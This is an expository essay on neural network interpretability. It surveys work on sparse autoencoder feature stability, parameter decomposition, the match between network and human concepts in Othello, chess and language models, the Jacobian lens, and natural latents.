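The latents that differ between seeds may matter less than we would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They estimated how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others, matching latents by the cosine similarity of their dictionary directions with a threshold of 0.7. The average was about 75%, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

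They then switched off latents of each kind and fed the reconstruction back into GPT-2. Because unstable latents are active less often, they removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still had only a small effect on reconstruction and next-word prediction, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned word fragments more often than those of stable latents (38.9% against 11.3%), and stable latents more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

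The unstable latents' directions also lay in similar regions across seeds. In a simulation, SAEs trained on features confined to a few dimensions found the right region every time but divided it differently. This supports the idea that each SAE picks its own axes within a region the network uses, much as rotated neurons can hide two clean features. But the regions in GPT-2 were large, so finding the same one twice tells us much less than finding the same plane twice would. Their effective dimension was 59–65% of the layer's, or more than 450 dimensions out of 768, compared with about 80% for the stable latents.

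Stability doesn't guarantee correctness either. Absorption lowers the penalty whatever the seed, so many SAEs could have the same error. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed, which may explain some of the agreement that others found among those SAEs.

A latent that merges features is not a mistake if the network itself merges them. But a dictionary that is too small also tends to merge correlated features, an error that Chanin and colleagues call *hedging*.

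A latent that responds to both dog heads and car fronts could reflect a merged feature in the network or a dictionary that was too small. Two separate latents could reflect two features or one feature that the dictionary split. To tell these cases apart, we have to change the latents' values and see whether later layers respond differently to each latent.

An SAE's objective can take the later layers into account during training. Dan Braun and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to keep the network's outputs the same when the reconstruction replaced the activation. Around one direction in which the activations varied a lot, an ordinary SAE used 593 latents, while an SAE trained on both the outputs and later activations used two. Disrupting that direction after the first word barely changed the network's output, so the 593 latents described variation that the network made little use of. However,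 SAEs trained on the outputs alone learned different latents from seed to seed.

### Decomposing the weights instead

Another approach is to take apart the network's weights and work out its features from what each part reads. We can write a layer's weight matrix as a sum of components of the form uvᵀ. Each component computes a weighted sum v · h of the layer's input h and writes the result along the direction u. If the network needs that component to produce its output, then v · h is a quantity the network uses, whether or not people have a name for it.

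The bear example shows why this could help. A dictionary's entries have to add up to the activation, which was (3, 4), but the entries for size, furriness and bears added up to twice that at their correct values of 3, 4 and 5. Components of the weights have to add up to the weights instead. If the next layer has one neuron for each of the three features, its weight matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three components, one for each row, add up to this matrix exactly, and applying them to the activation gives 3, 4 and 5. The same description can then include animals and attributes without double counting.

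The weights alone don't determine which components are right. We could also split the same matrix by columns, with one component for the effect of size on all three neurons and another for the effect of furriness. A method therefore has to depend on which components the network needs on which inputs. If the network needs only the bear neuron's calculation on some inputs, one component is enough there when we split by rows, but we need two when we split by columns.

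*Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, introduced by Braun and colleagues in 2025, looks for components that add up to the original weights, are individually simple, and are needed only a few at a time. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including some with superposition. Later that year, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues reduced the computation required by using components of the form uvᵀ and randomly weakening those that seemed unnecessary on a given input. A mechanism may consist of several of these components, and they left the problem of grouping them to future work.

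*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends this approach, previously tested mostly on toy models, to a whole small language model with four layers and about 67 million parameters. The new method also searches for the most damaging way to remove the components it has marked as unnecessary, because removing them at random might do little harm even if they matter. The researchers divided about 28 million weights into 38,912 components. Between 6,500 and 7,000 of these stayed in use, and the number hardly changed when they allowed half, twice or four times as many components. But when they trained transcoders (relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's calculation), the number of latents in use grew with the size of the dictionary.

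The stable number of components is encouraging, because a method that splits features freely should find more whenever it has more room. But stability doesn't show that the components are the right ones. After 320 steps of searching, the researchers could still find combinations of supposedly unnecessary components whose removal changed the model's output drastically. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has tested, on a network with known interference, whether these methods separate intended connections from the side effects of overlapping directions.

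Even if a component is correct, its v shows only how the network reads a feature, which can differ from the direction along which earlier layers store it. Different components may also read slightly different versions of what people would call one feature. The components would still bear directly on the dispute over dog heads and car fronts. The network treats the two as separate if one component reads the dog-head value, another reads the car-front value, and different photographs need each component. It treats them as one if the only component that uses either value reads their sum.

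## Do a network's distinctions match the ones people name?

A component that reads only the sum of the dog-head and car-front values responds to "dog head or car front". People understand that phrase, but hardly anyone would choose it as a category. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares a network's categories with the ones people name by treating both as sets. A human concept is the set of inputs it applies to, so "dog" is the set of activations that photographs of dogs produce. An SAE latent picks out the set of inputs on which it is active. Several latents together form a *unit*, which picks out the inputs on which all of them are active.

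### Detecting, separating and approximating

Zhang and colleagues define three ways in which a unit can match a concept:

- *Detection*: the unit is active on practically every input in the concept, and perhaps on others too.
- *Separation*: the unit is active on every input in the concept and on no other input in the data.
- *Approximation*: the two sets also nearly agree outside the data. The researcher chooses a probability distribution over all possible activations, and the error is the probability of landing in one set but not the other.

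Suppose a collection contains four photographs of dogs, three of cars and three of teapots. A latent that is active on the dogs and cars detects "dog" and "car" but separates neither. If another latent is active on the dogs and teapots, the unit made of both is active only where both latents are, which is on exactly the four dogs, so it separates "dog". The unit may still approximate "dog" badly, because both latents might also be active on wolves, and we can't check this with a collection that has no wolves.

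Matches can therefore be many-to-many. In an example from the paper, three latents cover "tiger", and one of them also covers "car". A search for latents that match "tiger" would find this shared latent, but the name that matches the latent itself is "tiger or car". Zhang and colleagues conclude that a latent is polysemantic only relative to a vocabulary, since its set of inputs is already a concept in their sense. They cite a 2026 essay in which Nick Cammarata argues that many seemingly polysemantic neurons detect a single coherent pattern. The one-concept side reached a similar position in 2022.

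The framework also shows which concepts a unit can separate. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several latents are active contains the straight line between any two of its points. We can apply this to the difference and sum codes, assuming that dog heads and car fronts never occur together.

| Concept | Difference code (dog 1, car −1, neither 0) | Sum code (dog 1, car 1, neither 0) |
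|---|---|---|
| dog head | one latent separates it | no unit separates it |
| car front | one latent separates it | no unit separates it |
| dog head or car front | no unit separates it | one latent separates it |
| neither | two latents separate it | one latent separates it |

In the difference code, any unit that is active at both 1 and −1 is also active at 0, so it can't separate "dog head or car front" from "neither". The two codes therefore suit opposite vocabularies. A later layer could still compute the disjunction by adding the outputs of two latents, so the limit applies only to individual units.

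If concepts are treated as sets of the things they apply to, the Babylonians' two concepts of Venus would count as one, because both apply to the same planet. The sets also don't show whether a network's later layers use the distinction between two concepts.

### The letter B, or something near it

Zhang and colleagues tested the match on 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, using 168,964 tokens labelled by the letters they begin with. The labels are nested exactly, since every token that begins with "st" also begins with "s". For each label, they took the latents active on at least 70% of the labelled tokens and selected the one active on the fewest tokens overall.

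For single letters, the tokens that activated the selected latent roughly matched the letter in only 5% of cases. Most of the latents were active on too many tokens. The latent for "b", for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and the latents tended to be active on tokens with the letter in second place. The closest description seems to be "the letter near the start", a category English speakers can understand but have little reason to use.

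The latents didn't preserve the nesting well either. In 78–98% of cases, the narrower label still lay inside the set selected for the wider one. But when the researchers compared the selected latents with each other, only 0.8% of 58,104 nested pairs had one set properly inside the other, and in 39% both labels led to the same latent. The prefix "tw" was placed under the latent for "w" rather than the one for "t", because its tokens lie in both sets and the "w" set is smaller.

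This changes how we might describe absorption, in which a latent for "short" takes over from the latent for words that begin with S. Zhang and colleagues found that almost none of the absorbing latents had a set of tokens contained in that of the latent they replaced. About half of their tokens did not begin with the relevant letter. A researcher who expects "words that begin with S" and "short" to form a hierarchy would see an exception, but the data also fit two overlapping categories that people hadn't thought of.

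Some unfamiliar categories were easy to describe. For example, one latent covered forms of "add" and another covered verbs connected with sorting. A simple rule described well the tokens on which both were active, which included "add", "insert" and "delete". Other combinations appeared meaningless, even though their latents were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

These results compare people's categories with an SAE's, and an SAE has its own biases. The task also concerns spelling, and a language model gets only indirect information about spelling because its input is whole tokens. A poor match here may therefore overstate the difference between people's concepts and the model's.

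### Black and white, mine and theirs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal next moves from lists of moves in Othello games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

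Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified about 20% of the squares, while nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer, misclassified about 2%. When the researchers edited an activation until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit that board. So the network had a usable record of the position, apparently in a nonlinear form.

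In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that the accuracy of linear probes depended on how the discs were labelled. The probes were right on about 99% of squares when the researchers labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The researchers could also change the network's predictions by adding the probes' directions to its activations or subtracting them.

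A little algebra shows why one vocabulary is linear and the other isn't. For a given square, let b be 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white disc and 0 if the square is empty. Let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then

m = b × t

is 1 for "mine", −1 for "theirs" and 0 for an empty square. If the layer stores m and t along separate directions, a probe can recover the color as m × t, because t² is 1. That product is not a weighted sum. When black and white discs are equally common on each player's turns, no weighted sum of m and t correlates with b at all. This is the XOR problem again, with color as the XOR of ownership and turn. Linear probes for color avoided complete failure partly because they could still recognise empty squares.

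"Mine" and "theirs" also make the task simpler, because the network needs only one rule for legal moves, where "black" and "white" would require a separate rule for each player. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two vocabularies. But a researcher who tried only linear probes for black and white could have concluded that the network had no accurate record of the board.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) later qualified the idea of an internal board. It describes a network that computes the state of each square from many narrow rules, each for a small part of the board, rather than from one general rule about trapped lines. The network can therefore use the same categories as a human player, "mine" and "theirs", but arrive at them quite differently.

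### Different boards, same legal moves

A network may also have coarser distinctions than people do. Consider two rows of an Othello board, from the point of view of the player about to move:

- mine, theirs, theirs, empty
- mine, mine, theirs, empty

The empty square is a legal move in both rows because playing there traps at least one opposing disc. The color of the second disc makes no difference to predicting legal moves along this row.

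Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which differences of this kind a trained network carries over to new tasks. They fine-tuned networks on small amounts of data for tasks that depend on the board, then looked at how the networks extended what they had learned to other positions. The networks tended to treat two positions alike when they allowed the same legal next moves, even if the boards differed, whereas a network organised around full boards should tell such positions apart. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often placed some discs wrongly but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

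The linear probes recovered nearly every square, which shows that the network's activations contain the positions of the discs. Vafa and colleagues instead measured which similarities guide the network when it learns something new from few examples. The two results are compatible because a network can keep a detail that has little influence on how it generalises.

The second disc may decide which moves are legal a few turns later, so training gives a transformer some reason to keep the full board at every position instead of merging such boards. But this isn't strictly necessary, because at later positions the transformer can still attend to the whole list of moves and recompute the disc's state.

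The equivalent test for dog heads and car fronts would be to train a classifier on a new task using dog photographs and see whether it extends the answer it learned to cars more than to teapots. If it did, the network would be grouping dogs with cars when it learns, even if a probe could tell them apart perfectly.

### Chess ideas without names

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so it's a natural place to look for useful distinctions that people lack. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for some and tried to teach them to grandmasters, in work first released in 2023 and published in 2025. Their method never needed a name for a concept:

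1. In a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a sparse direction in the network's activations with higher values along the preferred line.
2. They used positions with high values along that direction to train a weaker version of the network. If the weaker network then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions of the same kind, they counted the concept as teachable.
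3. They compared the direction with activations from AlphaZero's own games and from human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better.
4. Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and then tried new puzzles.

All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often at the end than at the start. Four players are too few to establish how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with unusual puzzles. The filters removed any concept that the weaker network couldn't learn, so the result doesn't show that people could learn most of what AlphaZero distinguishes. The grandmasters may also have learned a different rule from AlphaZero's that picks the same moves in the test positions, just as a unit can separate a concept in one collection without approximating it elsewhere.

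Even so, the experiment gives good reason to think that people can learn a concept they have no word for. The players learned from examples, as children learn many ordinary concepts. The experiment also shows that an outside standard can support a claim about an unnamed concept. Schut and colleagues used the quality of the moves, so they didn't have to rely on whether a group of positions looked meaningful to them.

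### Odd pairings that recur

Without such a standard, we might look for unfamiliar groupings that appear in several networks, because a grouping found in only one could be an accident of training. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for such groupings in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, two small language models from different developers, using SAEs with 32,768 latents each. They selected pairs of latents whose directions overlapped strongly (a cosine similarity above 0.4) but whose written descriptions had little in common, and they required each pair to have a counterpart with similar descriptions in the other model.

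Two larger language models then judged whether the 459,229 selected pairs had a less obvious connection, such as a shared cause or a common situation. At least one model found a plausible link in 27.7% of cases. Both rejected a pair that joined Beethoven with expressions of frustration. The researchers later suggested that texts about Beethoven often mention his deafness and suffering, so a rejected pair may still be connected.

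In another test, GPT-5-mini compared 3,800 strongly overlapping pairs with pairs whose descriptions were equally dissimilar but whose directions overlapped much less. It chose the strongly overlapping pair as more closely related 64.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Some of the odd pairings therefore probably reflect real associations, as the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" does in the word networks.

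The remaining pairings are weak evidence for shared concepts without human names. A dictionary with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so even a large number of matches may be a small proportion. Language models wrote the descriptions, and a vague description can make two related latents look unrelated. Two features with overlapping directions may also still be separate concepts, since later layers may separate them easily. Gong and colleagues give a reason to doubt that networks combine features purely at random, but they do not yet identify a set of concepts that networks have and people lack.

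### How a human label can mislead

The opposite mistake is to find a human concept where the network has none. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in random directions about as often as in BERT's own coordinates. The researchers gave two main explanations. First, sentences that lie far along the same direction tend to be near one another in the activation space, and nearby sentences tend to have similar meanings. Second, every collection of text covers only a narrow part of the language, so the same neuron could seem to have one clear meaning in one collection and a different one in another.

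A unit that responds to both dog heads and car fronts could easily seem to represent only one of them. Someone who looked for its strongest responses among pet photographs would label it "dog head", while someone who used street scenes would label it "car front". Each could confirm the label on new photographs from the same source without discovering that the unit also responds to the other object.

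Testing a label on new examples therefore helps only if those examples differ enough from the ones it was based on. In the Gemma test, a written rule for the "b" latent had an F1 score of 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. (F1 is 1 only if the rule covers everything it should and nothing else.) An ordinary check on held-out data would have passed the rule, even though the rule missed much of what the latent did.

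Researchers now have several alternatives to a single label based on the strongest examples. They can predict when a latent will be active, score the prediction on inputs of all kinds, including ones where the latent should be inactive, and compare the score with that of random directions. They can also allow for more than one meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system in which language models draft an explanation that keeps every plausible cue, break it into simple conditions, and group those into separate meanings. For the dog-and-car unit, such a system could return both "dog heads" and "car fronts". But it starts from the inputs that activate a neuron most, so it may miss what the neuron does at lower values.

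All of these replacements describe what makes a neuron or latent active, so they can't show how the network uses that activity. Another approach is to start from the output and look for the directions that push the network towards a given word.

### Directions linked to words

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee, who had also worked on the curve for character counts, and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For every token in the vocabulary, they compute the direction in a middle layer that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. Let uₜ be the vector that the last layer uses to score token t, and let J be a matrix that describes how a small change in the middle layer alters the last layer, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts. The direction for token t is

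vₜ = Jᵀuₜ

and a small change δ in the middle layer changes the score of t by about vₜ · δ on average. The averaging matters because a direction might lead to a word in one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt. The researchers call the method the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for the matrix J.

Usually no more than about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once, and combinations of that size account for at most 10% of the variance of the model's activations in any layer. To test whether this small part matters, the researchers built a vector for each of many concepts from the activations that followed "Tell me about" and the concept's name. They split each vector into a word-linked part, which held a median of only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder.

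They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped in another item from the category:

| What the researchers swapped | The new item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| the word directions themselves | 88% of trials |
| the word-linked part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| the remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

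Directions defined by words can affect a model's answer even when the model never says those words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

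The "spider" direction might already have contained some of the answer "8", so swapping it could have changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer at different depths. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses "spider" to find the answer, and so that this human concept is also part of the model's computation.

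Much of the model's processing does not depend on these word-linked directions. When the researchers swapped Spanish for French in them, the model identified the language of a Spanish passage as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Similarly, while the model was deciding where to break lines, number words for the character count were almost absent from these directions, and swapping them made no difference. They appeared when the prompt asked for the count, and swapping them then changed the answer.

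A model can represent the same fact in two forms, one linked to a word and one not. People can name a character count or a language, but the model can use either without the directions that correspond to those names. Variance also doesn't measure how many concepts a model has, so the small share of variance doesn't mean that 90% of the model consists of concepts people can't name.

The method also favors human vocabulary because it makes one direction per token. It can't find a concept that no token expresses, and it handles phrases of several tokens poorly. Neel Nanda argues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) that concepts and tokens are very unlikely to correspond one to one. For instance, many models split numbers into digits but probably still have a direction for twenty-two.

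Anthropic invited that commentary, which also reports the first independent check. Nanda writes that his team replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He isn't convinced of all the finer details and thinks some may not hold in other models. The main finding is therefore no longer based only on one company's own models, but with a single replication, other models could still differ.

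According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the lens preferentially finds directions along which small changes grow strongly and coherently as they pass through the network. A feature could matter to a particular calculation without having that property, so the absence of a word from the lens's output is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

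### Will more capable networks share people's concepts?

The two sides of the 2022 exchange disagreed about whether networks' features would match human concepts more closely as networks became more capable and general. The one-concept side predicted that they would in many domains, and that superhuman systems might then find other concepts that worked even better.

John Wentworth and David Lorell have worked out conditions under which two systems must have translatable concepts, whatever their internal design. They call a variable that meets these conditions a *natural latent* (this has nothing to do with the latents of an SAE). Suppose we divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A variable Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

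- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, neither part of the observations gives any further information about the other.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out Λ from either part alone.

For example, let X₁ be the left half of a photograph and X₂ the right half. Suppose every photograph shows either a dog or a car, recognisable from each half, and the halves have nothing else in common. Then Λ, which takes the values "dog" and "car", is a natural latent.

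Now suppose a network makes the same predictions about these photographs as we do, but uses some variable M of its own to explain why the two halves go together. M satisfies mediation. Let q be the probability, given a particular value of M, that the left half shows a dog. The two halves always agree, so q is also the probability that the right half shows a dog, and the probability that both do. But once we know M, the halves are independent, so the probability that both show a dog is q × q. Therefore

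q = q²

and q must be 0 or 1. Knowing M always settles whether the photograph shows a dog or a car. The network may use a very different variable from ours, but ours can be computed from it.

A merged concept of "dog or car" fails this test. If dogs and cars are equally common, knowing only that a photograph shows one of them leaves q at ½. Independence would then require a quarter of these photographs to show a dog on the left and a car on the right, but none do. The merged variable doesn't explain why the halves match, so it can't be M in the argument.

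Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions in which the conditions hold only approximately. Their result is a reason to expect some shared concepts, but its assumptions exclude many interesting cases. An image classifier doesn't have to predict one half of a photograph from the other, so it may have no variable that satisfies mediation. The number of characters in a line isn't redundant, because neither half of the line determines it. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, and a linear probe might not find it, as with the colors of Othello discs.

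Measurements so far support part of the prediction. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, applied the Jacobian lens to language and vision models from different developers. For 23 language models in five families, they measured the angles between the directions for 1,456 English words. They scored how well the pattern of angles in one model matched that in another, from about 0 for unrelated patterns to 1 for proportional ones. Between models from different families, average agreement rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. When they shuffled the words, agreement was 0.002.

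This agreement isn't automatic, because a change of coordinates can alter all the angles without changing what the model does. It also doesn't come entirely from the vectors that score words at the output, which agreed at 0.64 by themselves. Murphy and Brostow used some of the words to find a rotation that fitted one model's directions to another's, and it also worked on words they had left out. When they added the rotated difference between "elephant" and "dog" to a second model's representation of a photograph of a dog, its output described an elephant.

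The rotation even worked between language models and image classifiers that had never received text. This makes it unlikely that the models agree only because they were trained on similar documents. However, the classifiers were trained on ImageNet's labels, which people chose, and the comparison uses English words, so it would miss any category shared by all the models that has no English name. Agreement rose with the number of parameters up to about a billion and then levelled off.

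Models that agree with each other may still not agree with people. In 2023, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how well vision models agree with people, using tasks in which people look at three objects and choose the odd one out. A model's choice is the object left over when the two with the most similar representations are paired. The training data and objective affected agreement much more than the model's size or architecture, which made little difference. The models represented food and animals in a fairly human way, but did worse on objects connected with royalty or sport.

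That study predates today's models, and image classifiers may be a poor guide to systems trained on large amounts of human writing. But it compared networks with people, which is the comparison the prediction concerns, while Murphy and Brostow compared models with one another. Networks could become more alike without becoming more like people, especially if they face similar data and tasks that people don't. The pairs of latents that recur in GPT-2 and Pythia may be a small example of this, and so may the way Othello networks group boards by their legal moves.
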